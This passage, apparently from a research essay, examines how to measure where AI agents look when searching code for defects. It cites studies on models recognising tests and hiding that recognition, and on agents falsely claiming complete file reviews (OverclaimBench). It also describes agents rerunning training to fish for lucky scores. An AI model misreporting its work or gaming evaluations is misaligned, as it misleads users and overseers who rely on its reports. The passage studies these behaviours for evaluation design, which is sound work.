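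Nine of the 14 students with the open question found the gorilla (64%), compared with 5 of the 19 who had hypotheses (26%). Yanai and Lercher describe the first group as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio (4.8, P = 0.034). The first group's percentage was about 2.4 times as high. The hypotheses didn't require a plot, and students who had them often never made one, which is equivalent to never opening the file in the payments example.

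The evidence is modest, as the comparison includes only 33 students. In *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculated that the results were about six times more probable if hypotheses hinder discovery than if they have no effect. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of a hindrance is now 86%. The comparison also leaves out many students. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the original instructions, reports that 164 students received them.

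Those instructions differed in more than the hypotheses. Only the open version told students to examine the data appropriately and asked what they noticed, which may have encouraged them to make a plot. Both versions told students to assume that steps and body mass index were normally distributed, which was false because the data formed the shape of a gorilla. A matched test would change one of these things at a time.

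*The data-hypothesis relationship*, a published critique, objects that noticing an irrelevant gorilla has little in common with making a discovery, and that a meteorologist who misses a gorilla-shaped cloud has not failed. Yanai and Lercher's reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, describes the design as a homage to the psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. The critique's objection is weaker than it looks because the picture proves that the data are fake and any correlation in them is meaningless. Still, a student could see the gorilla and not realise that it mattered. The double charge avoids this dispute because it plainly matters to the reader of a release note.

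The same blog post describes a test of the open question on ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old. Each made a scatter plot, reported averages and missed the gorilla. Neither recognised it even when shown an image of the plot and asked about it. ChatGPT 4o said that the points had accidentally formed an artistic pattern, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that the data looked artificial. The models failed to notice what was in a plot they had made, whereas many of the students had never made one. The post does not include a test of the version with hypotheses, so it does not show whether hypotheses would have made the models do worse.

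Later tests suggest that expectations were part of the problem. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly reversed relationships in well-known datasets and asked three models to plot and describe them. The models often described the familiar pattern instead of the one in the plot. Altman and Couch (2026) followed up in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* by giving models datasets with neutral names such as "x" and "y". The models described 85% to 100% of these plots correctly, so they could read plots, but they seem not to have checked them carefully when the data looked familiar. Telling a model to start by describing only the visual pattern raised accuracy to 92% on new datasets with misleading names, but didn't help with the famous ones.

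*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) comes closest to the student experiment. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated finding that could be life-threatening. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the unrelated finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Shin used the same scenarios for both requests and compared the results with McNemar's test. On 24 of the scenarios, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reported the unrelated finding at least 83% of the time when given narrow requests, while GPT-5 never reported it in the runs that produced an answer.

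These effects are large, but every model received the dangerous finding in a short text, so the experiment measures what models leave out of a report. Measuring where they look requires a repository too large for the agent to read in full within its budget, and a log of the files it opened.

Experiments like these also need to check for false claims. *Jurassic Mark* (2021), a study of people who overlooked a dinosaur in a scatter plot, also asked participants whether they had seen a gorilla, though no plot contained one. Shin showed models chest images with no added object. When asked to describe anything unexpected, GPT-4o reported one 36% of the time. The payments test uses clean repositories for the same purpose.

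### Faults in the test itself

Model-generated text may contain patterns that give away the answer. The planted file might be the longest, or the only one with no spelling mistakes. Pasternak and colleagues asked GPT-5 to solve five of their samples from such patterns alone, and revised their method until it couldn't. In the payments test, the tester can check for this by making a similar but harmless edit in another file. If agents open or flag that file just as often, they are reacting to signs of editing.

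An agent might also guess the problem, since double charging is a well-known mistake in retry code. The tester can check for this by sending the request without the repository. If the agent's note still warns about double charges, the tester should credit a warning in the real test only when the log shows that the agent read the relevant lines.

If nearly every run finds the defect in every condition, or almost none does, the all-clear appears to have no effect. Testers can use trial runs to bring the baseline detection rate to about 60%, but that figure then reflects their choices and doesn't estimate how often agents miss faults in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues developed their scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results against it. It is safer to adjust the difficulty with a model that won't be in the comparison.

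Real code probably contains faults that the tester doesn't know about. Such a fault shows up when several agents report the same unlisted problem in both the clean and faulty versions. Someone should investigate each such report before counting it as a false alarm, and if the problem is real, repair it in every version and repeat the affected runs. Someone should also check the test materials. Shin later checked twelve supposed chest images and found two duplicated scenes, an anatomical drawing and a photograph of equipment.

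The scaffold can also cause a failure that looks like the model's. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that AI research agents never explored their data on their own in baseline runs. But most such agents had explicit built-in instructions to avoid this kind of exploration.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may search differently than it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test session as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Li and colleagues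 treat these figures as an upper bound on how often a model would recognise a test unprompted, because their question raised the possibility.

Making a test more realistic helps only partly. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) recreated 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages, and the recreations were still clearly less realistic than the originals, even though the tasks were the same. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. Writing a release note is an ordinary task, which helps because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition of a test depended more on the task's plausibility than on the scenario's realism. The tester can make the surroundings more convincing by starting from a real repository with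 its real history.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which stated suspicion had little effect on the answers of open-weight models, and another in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. The kind of test a model suspects may also matter. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought someone was testing its abilities than when it thought they were testing its safety. In the payments case, an agent that suspects a test of thoroughness might search harder, while one that suspects a test of obedience might write the note and stop.

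The comparison between conditions is most distorted when the all-clear itself makes agents suspicious. Suppose an unsuspecting agent finds the defect 60% of the time without an all-clear and 40% with one, while a suspicious agent finds it 90% of the time either way. If the agent is suspicious in 10% of runs in both conditions, the all-clear lowers the overall rate from 63% to 45%, close to the 20-point drop for unsuspecting agents. If the all-clear raises the share of runs with a suspicious agent to 50%, the overall rate goes from 63% to 65%, and the all-clear seems harmless.

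Discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test does not solve this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning, though it could still infer from the prompt that it was being tested. Discarding runs can also leave the conditions unequal, because the all-clear may affect which runs are discarded.

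A better check is to have a model rate how test-like the sessions from each condition look, as Li and colleagues did. The tester should compare only sessions from the same agent, since Li and colleagues found that ratings also depended on which model wrote the session. If sessions with an all-clear look more like tests, the tester should reword the all-clear and run the conditions again. Similar ratings make the difference between conditions more credible, but the 60% baseline could still be higher or lower than the rate in real work. If the agent recognises the test too often, the tester may have to withhold a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

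## Scoring where an agent looked

Each run gives the tester a release note and a log. The note either warns about the double charge or it doesn't. The log can help explain why, but first the tester has to reduce a long list of commands and outputs to a few numbers. Each of these numbers can make a search look better or worse than it was.

### What counts as looking

The loosest rule counts a file as inspected if its name appears in any tool's output. Under that rule, an agent that lists the files in the payments repository has inspected all 40 with one command. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which tests a code index inside a coding agent, compares this rule with one that counts only the files an agent chose to search, read or edit. The loose rule inflates the score of the agent with the index, because the index returns lists of file names that the agent may never follow up on.

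In OverclaimBench, their benchmark of file reviews, Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched only when a tool's output has shown the agent at least one line that occurs in no other file. A file name doesn't count, and neither does a licence notice that several files share. They apply a stricter rule to defects, counting one as read only when every line needed to recognise it has appeared. For the double charge, that would mean the line inside the retry loop and the lines in the bank client file.

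Some measures also require the tester to sort commands by purpose, which is less reliable than matching text. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) used a program to sort the actions in 143,209 coding-agent runs into kinds such as searching, reading and editing. In a sample of 500 actions, the program's choice of main kind matched the consensus of six AI models 82.4% of the time.

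### How much the agent covered

Coverage, measured in files touched or lines read, shows when an agent never looked near the fault. Counting files exaggerates how much an agent read, since a file counts as touched after the agent reads one line. In OverclaimBench, 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. Counting lines measures depth better, but it gives a line of test data the same weight as a line of the retry loop.

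An agent can raise both counts by reading indiscriminately. Suppose the 40 payments files are equally long and the budget allows an agent to read 13. An agent that picked files at random would open both files needed to see the double charge in only 10% of runs. Another agent that opens both in half its runs has the same coverage but chooses far better. The tester should therefore compare how often an agent reaches the defect with how often random reading would on the same budget.

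Low coverage can be a sign of skill. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, observe that radiologists tend to look at less of an image as they gain expertise. They cite a study by Rubin and colleagues in which radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, but that tissue contained 75% of the nodules, the small growths they were looking for. A random 26% of the tissue would have contained about a third as many.

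### Effort, order and timing

The share of effort given to each place is the quantity optimised in search theory. Measuring it exposes an agent that opens the retry file and leaves almost at once, and is the most direct way to see what an all-clear changed. The tester can count the text the agent received from each file, the tool calls it made there or the text it generated about the file, but these counts may give different results. For example, printing 2,000 lines of test data takes one call but uses much of the reading budget, and the agent may not use the result. The tester should choose one of these counts as the measure of effort before the runs.

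Time to first contact is the amount of budget used by the time the last necessary line appears. It distinguishes an agent that went straight to the retry file from one that worked through the repository in alphabetical order. Runs that never reach the defect have no time to first contact, and leaving them out makes an agent that gives up early look better than it is. Suppose one agent reaches the defect in 20% of runs, always within the first tenth of its budget, while another reaches it in 80%, typically about halfway through. The first agent has the better average time because the average covers only the runs that reached the defect. Plotting the share of all runs that have reached the defect at each point in the budget avoids this problem.

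*ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents find the code they need, scores the order of inspection. If R(t) is the share of the needed code that the agent has seen by step t, and the run has T steps, the score is the average of R over the run:

score = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)) / T

An agent that sees all the needed code at the second of ten steps scores 0.9, and one that sees it all at the ninth scores 0.2. But T is the number of steps the agent chose to take, so an agent can raise its score by continuing after it has seen everything. The first agent would have scored only 0.5 if it had stopped at step two. Averaging over the whole step budget, and carrying the final value of R through any unused steps, fixes this.

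The order in which an agent looks at files also depends on what its tools show it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to locate the files behind a reported issue. The best predictor of the agent's next action was the set of file paths it had just seen in a tool's output, rather than the links between files in the code. An early visit to the retry file may therefore mean only that the file was near the top of a listing. Shuffling the listing between runs would show whether that was the reason.

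Badertdinov and Golubev measure how long an agent keeps working after it stops making progress by counting the actions that follow its last successful edit or passing test. For a reviewer, the equivalent tail is whatever it reads after its last new finding. This measure catches an agent that keeps searching where there is nothing left to find, but it can only be applied in hindsight, once it is clear which finding was the last. An auditor who finds one fault and sensibly checks for others will also have a long tail, and in a repository with no defects the whole run counts as tail. Longer runs need not have longer tails. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to extra-high, its actions rose from 31 to 54 per run. Exploring and reading accounted for about 13 of the additional actions, and the tail became half an action shorter.

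Search regret scores the agent's whole division of effort with one number. Suppose the log shows that the agent spent two and a half hours on A, half an hour on B and none on C, the three folders with fault probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. That split had a 58% chance of success, against 66% for the best one, so the regret is 8 percentage points. Luck doesn't affect the score, because the regret is the same whether or not the agent found the fault.

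The regret score is only as accurate as the tester's probabilities and detection function. If the agent had good evidence that the tester's probabilities left out, a sensible choice will look like a mistake. The tester can estimate the detection function by assigning the agent to a single folder, varying its budget and recording how often it finds a defect there. Even then, every hour the agent spends in the right place improves its score, however poorly it reads the code.

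### Separating looking from recognising

An agent can fail at three stages, so the tester can split its success rate into three factors:

P(success) = P(looked) × P(recognised given looked) × P(resolved given recognised)

In the payments test, an agent has looked if it has read every necessary line. It has recognised the fault if it has worked out that those lines can cause a second charge, and it has resolved the fault if it then warns someone. Two agents can have the same success rate for different reasons:

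| | Looked | Recognised given looked | Resolved given recognised | Success | Out of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | 50 looked, 40 recognised, 36 resolved |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% | 90 looked, 45 recognised, 36 resolved |

Agent 1 mostly fails because it doesn't look at the faulty code, while Agent 2 mostly fails because it reads that code but doesn't recognise the fault. If Agent 1 looked there as often as Agent 2 does and nothing else changed, it would succeed 65% of the time. Agent 2 would succeed only 40% of the time even if it always looked there, but 58% of the time if it recognised the fault as often as Agent 1 does.

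These projections assume that one factor can change without affecting the others. Agent 1 may open the retry file mainly when it already suspects something. If so, making it open the file every time would lower its recognition rate. Giving each agent the two files and nothing else would test this.

The multiplication is exact only if every success passes through all three stages. *RepoNav* (2026) reports similar rates for agents that search code: how often the right file becomes available, how often the agent then inspects it, and how often inspection leads to the right answer. It warns against multiplying these rates to get the final score, because the stages are coarse and don't cover every route an agent can take. One such route in the payments test would be a lucky guess about double charging.

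Recognition is the hardest stage to observe. An agent that goes straight from the retry loop to the bank client, or writes a test with a slow bank, has probably noticed a problem. Asking it afterwards whether the retry file contained a fault doesn't help much, because the agent can learn of the problem from the question. When there is no reliable sign of recognition, the tester can merge the last two factors into the share of runs in which the agent reported the fault, counting only runs in which it read the faulty code. This share is 72% for Agent 1 and 40% for Agent 2, so it still distinguishes them.

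Real agents with nearly equal success rates differ in how they work. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold with different models and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures, such as the share of actions spent exploring. Two halves of the same agent's runs differed that much only 6.4% of the time.

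### How radiologists miss nodules

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody made a similar division in 1978 by recording clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They sorted the missed nodules into three classes:

- **Scanning errors**, about 30% of misses: the eyes never rested on or near the nodule.
- **Recognition errors**, about 25%: the eyes rested there briefly and moved on.
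- **Decision errors**, about 45%: the eyes stayed long enough to suggest that the nodule had drawn the clinician's attention, but the clinician didn't report it.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a rule that counted a gaze within 2.8 degrees of a nodule as looking at it. The rule used a viewing time of 600 milliseconds to separate recognition errors from decision errors.

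These percentages are shares of the misses, so we also need the overall miss rate to calculate the three factors. Suppose the clinicians missed 40 of 100 nodules. They would have failed to look at 12, looked at 10 without recognising them, and recognised 18 but decided not to report them. The factors would be 88%, 89% and 77%, which multiply to 60%. In this example, scanning errors account for 30% of the misses even though the clinicians looked at 88% of the nodules.

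The line between recognition and decision errors is uncertain. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* notes that it is set by a single time limit, although some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The share of each error type also changes with the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors made up a relatively small share of the misses in one study of lung CT scans, and scanning errors almost disappeared when readers watched a virtual flight through the colon. The 1978 figures are therefore a poor guide to how AI agents' misses would divide among the error types.

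Individual radiologists can differ as much as the two hypothetical agents. In the lung CT study by Rubin and colleagues, which used 157 nodules, one radiologist looked at 100 nodules (64%) and identified 47 of those (47%), according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Another looked at 124 (79%) and identified 103 of those (83%). The second radiologist identified more nodules partly because they looked at more, but mostly because they recognized a larger share of the ones they looked at.

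### OverclaimBench

OverclaimBench applies log-based measures to AI agents at scale and compares what the agents did with what they told the user. Smyth and colleagues built five review tasks, each ending in a one-page brief.

| Scenario | Material | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | A billing service | 100 | 4, including stored card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | An organisation's cloud configuration | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
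| Release check | A payments service | 221 | 4, including a missing permission check |
| Proof review | Mathematical lemmas | 240 | 3 incorrect proof steps |
| Sprint planning | A software team's backlog | 519 | 3, including a backup that fails silently |

Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues registered each defect with a description and the exact files and lines that a reader would need. They ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Eight commercial models used their makers' own agent software, and four open-weight models used Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Every scenario fitted within every commercial model's context window, so those agents had room to read everything.

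In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Another model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete runs had misleading reports (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Repeating each judgement eight times changed the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

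Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Among agents with incomplete reviews, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, those that didn't mention that files were left out missed 42.0%, and those that admitted it missed 76.8%. A false claim is therefore not in itself a sign of an especially poor search. The agents that admitted it missed the most partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to detect. False claims are harmful because they give the user no reason to check further.

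Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the rest. Since they reported about half of all the planted defects, these rates imply that they had read the full evidence for about 60% of the defects, and that about four-fifths of the defects they missed were ones they had not fully read. For the radiologists, 30% of misses were scanning errors, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a chest X-ray is a single image, while an agent that read two of the three passages needed for a defect counts as not having read it.

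The other fifth of the misses were defects that the agent read in full but did not report. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra read all four files that held defects and reported two of the four. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 opened the file with the disabled fraud alarm and didn't mention the alarm.

To look more closely at such failures, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one in front of it. They offer this as an interpretation, since a model could also notice a defect and lose track of it before writing the report.

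In 1,200 further runs with six models, the researchers either required the agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are additional agents that it directs, or prohibited it from doing so. Requiring delegation raised the average share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. This supports the view that agents miss many defects because they don't read the relevant lines. It doesn't show that delegation helps agents choose better places to look, because the agents with subagents found more defects by reading more.

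Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But fewer reviews were incomplete, and the share of all runs with explicit false claims fell from 34.5% to 16.3%.

These rates come from demanding tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to require thorough review, so they don't estimate how often agents skip files in ordinary work. Agents also don't always need to touch every file or read every line. One GPT-5.6-sol run found all three errors after touching all 240 proofs but reading only 57% of the lines.

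### What agents read and what they use

*ContextBench* measures a gap between finding code and using it. It contains 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories, and each task is to fix a reported issue. Experienced developers started from a known fix and marked the code someone would need to produce it. As a check, a model such as GPT-5 had five attempts to write a fix that passed the official tests, using only the marked code.

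The benchmark logs the code each agent inspects. Before submitting a fix, the agent must also list the code it relied on. Recall is the share of the needed lines that appear in this list, and precision is the share of the listed lines that were needed. Of the needed code that the agent actually saw, evidence drop is the share that it left off its list. *ContextBench* tested four models from 2025 with the same simple scaffold:

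| Model | Recall | Precision | Evidence drop | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 43% | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision but fixed the fewest issues, because it left out more than two-thirds of the needed lines. Scoring on precision alone would reward an agent for looking at very little. The evidence drop is harder to interpret, since an agent may use code and forget to list it, or list code it never used.

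*ContextBench* also measures redundancy, the share of each step's reading that the agent had already seen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest redundancy, at 71%, but also fixed the most issues. Rereading can be wasteful, but it can also be useful. For example, an agent may need to return to the retry loop after learning how the bank recognises duplicates.

An agent can narrow its search too early, as one did when asked to fix the handling of time zones in Django, a web framework that works with several databases. It searched for a function name that exists only in the MySQL code, then concentrated on that folder. It changed only the MySQL code, although it had seen the SQLite and Oracle folders in a listing and had reproduced the bug in SQLite. A count of files touched would show that it never opened the other folders, while the log also shows that it had good reason to open them.

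Every *ContextBench* task states the problem, so the benchmark's scores describe how agents search when they are given the problem. An agent looking for a fault that no one has described has no issue report to draw its first search term from.

### How much a question can teach

Another way to score a search is by how much the agent could expect to learn from each step, given what it knew at the time. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, from asking a question. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers are equally likely, and none if the asker already knows the answer.

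Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used this measure in a version of the game Battleship. A captain tries to sink hidden ships on an 8-by-8 board with at most 40 shots, and may ask a partner who can see the board up to 15 yes-or-no questions. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and the partner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, a question's expected gain is:

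gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. Grand and colleagues set ε at 0.1, so the best possible question is worth 0.531 bits. A question with a 10% chance of a yes is worth 0.21 bits.

By this measure, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's provided no information, because the captain could already have worked out the answer. GPT-5 and the 42 human players rarely asked such questions. Grand and colleagues then had each model propose up to ten questions and used the formula to choose the best. This raised the gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, to as much as 94.2% of the maximum.

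Better questions alone raised the two weaker models' targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.021 to 0.026. When software also used the answers to choose each shot and to decide when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764. The weaker models had been getting useful information but failing to act on it, as Agent 2 does when it reads the faulty code but doesn't recognise the fault.

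Information gain can also favour a step that is unlikely to find anything. Suppose a single fault has a 90% chance of being in folder A and a 10% chance of being in folder B, and checking either folder is perfectly reliable. Both checks are worth 0.47 bits, because either one settles where the fault is. But an agent with time for only one check should choose A, where it is nine times as likely to find the fault.

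The measure also requires a list of possibilities and their probabilities. In Battleship, software can generate boards that fit everything the captain has seen. But nobody can list every defect a repository might contain, so a tester can calculate information gain only for a narrower question, such as which of three folders holds the planted defect.

### Why neither the agent's account nor the log is enough

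Asking the agent where it looked would take much less work than analysing its log, but the answers are unreliable. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents.

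People are also bad at remembering where they looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which participants viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. An agent has an advantage because its earlier commands may still be in its context, but it can easily write a plausible account of a thorough search without checking them. If testers scored agents on such accounts, they would also reward exaggeration.

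The log is better evidence of what reached the model, but it can't show what the model did with it. When an agent prints a 300-line file, all 300 lines enter its context, and the log looks the same whether the model analyzed the retry loop or ignored it. Eye tracking is more detailed but has the same weakness. Wu and Wolfe describe a study in which 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice a gorilla inserted into a lung scan, although their eyes rested on it for an average of a third of a second.

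It is also hard to tell from a log which step caused a failure. He et al. asked models to identify the decisive step in a run, and the models systematically blamed different steps when they could also see what happened later. They then tried to measure each step's effect by restarting runs from that point, but the effects were too weak to measure precisely at an affordable cost. It is safer to use many runs to score how an agent divides its effort than to mark individual steps as right or wrong.

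Comparisons are also more reliable than absolute figures. Wu and Wolfe note that any estimate of how much of an image a radiologist examined depends on an assumption about how far around each point of gaze the eye can see detail. That assumption matters much less when they compare two conditions, because it affects both in the same way. Similarly, in the payments test, a claim that an agent examined 30% of the repository depends heavily on what counts as examining, much more than a finding that it read half as much of the retry file after Mei's all-clear as after Dana's.

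## Judging the choice of research question when there is no answer key

The tester in the payments test knows where the double charge is, but open research has no planted answer to check a choice against. A researcher who picks one question out of hundreds may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and may never learn what the other questions would have led to. Anyone who wants to score the choice therefore needs a substitute for an answer key.

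| Substitute | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Whether the agent prefers the proposals that experienced researchers prefer | Good questions that experts undervalue |
| Later recognition | Whether other researchers took up the work | Good work that few people noticed |
| Prediction of results | Whether the agent can tell which ideas will work | Whether an idea that works is important |
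| Confirmed finds | Whether there was something to find where the agent looked | Anything in places where nobody looked |

Predictions are the easiest of these to check, since running the experiment shows whether they were right. But an agent can raise its accuracy by sticking to experiments with obvious outcomes. An experiment with a 95% chance of working scores only 0.29 bits out of a possible one on the information measure used for the Battleship questions. That measure doesn't account for how much the answer matters.

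### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as people who work on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

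When a researcher's first scores favored one proposal over another, researchers outside their discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence, but still no better than chance for the rest. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer for each.

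Baig and colleagues estimated how well an expert would do by using scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair for the same question. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so the team drew one score for each at random, sometimes from different people, and checked which was higher. Excluding ties, the proposal with the higher score was the correct answer in 77% of 85 pairs. Other ways of applying the ten-pair limit gave 70% to 82%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

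Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, narrowly above chance. The other frontier models did not do clearly better than guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question right. Models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A judge that makes this mistake would be of little use to the release-note agent, whose request is about refunds while the serious fault is elsewhere.

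Commenting on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. One of the authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

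Models may be better at smaller choices, such as the next step in a project already under way. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Anthropic tested its models on this choice using real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's suggestion beat the human researcher's 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos's did so 60% of the time.

### Later recognition

In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) replaced expert opinion with citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. They collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them to 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They ranked these by average citations per month over the first 15 months. They then showed a model the core ideas of two papers at a time, without results, and had it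 recommend one. The model's score was the correlation between the ranking produced by its choices and the citation ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did badly, even when the prompt told them to maximise citation velocity. Summaries of 300 to 400 words helped little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its score rose to 0.525. Mahajan and colleagues took that score as a rough lower bound for superhuman judgment and concluded that the models, now about a year old, fell short of it.

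They did not conclude that the models were worse than people, because they had no human scores to compare with. The task may be very hard for people too. Requiring 20 citations removes most weak papers, so a judge has to tell good papers from very good ones. All 38 papers were also published, so the test hardly measures whether a model can recognise an idea that will fail.

### Rewarding what authorities already favour

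Both benchmarks reward an agent for sharing established researchers' preferences, which is close to the bias that a test of search allocation is meant to detect. For example, an agent that skips the retry file because a respected colleague considers it settled would pass if that colleague had also supplied the correct answers.

In TASTE, this preference affects the proposals as well as the answers. An AI agent selected proposals partly for their similarity to ones researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Baig and colleagues judged that this improved the proposals but made them less novel. They asked their ten researchers to grade as mentors on that programme would. A single researcher supplied the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs. The confidence filter also tends to remove contested cases. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations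 about, for example, how well a technique would work, and in some of those an unpopular view may turn out to be right.

High agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. If two researchers erred independently and equally often, 77% agreement would mean each picked the better proposal about 87% of the time. But if they had absorbed the same preferences from their field, they could agree just as often and both be wrong about what matters.

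Baig and colleagues defend the use of human judgment by arguing that such questions have no verifiable answer, and that a model able to predict experts' views could stand in for their feedback. They acknowledge that ten researchers may not represent the field. Their argument is a good reason to use TASTE to decide whether a model could replace a reviewer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what reviewers overlook. Mahajan and colleagues concede more, calling citation velocity a flawed measure that may reflect the authors' prestige or access to computing power.

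Training on such measures could strengthen the bias. Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained models on journals' decisions and reached 59% accuracy, compared with 42% for panels of editors and 31% for frontier models. An agent that used a model like this to choose its questions would tend to neglect whatever journals neglect. A tester could check for this by including in the test older proposals that experts rejected but that later proved right.

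### Choosing what to try and carrying it out

A tester can also let agents do the research and judge what they produce. The outcome depends on both what the agent tried and how well it did the work, and these are hard to separate.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique from human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

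GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both agents also used part of their budget to repeat nearly identical training runs in the hope of a lucky score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

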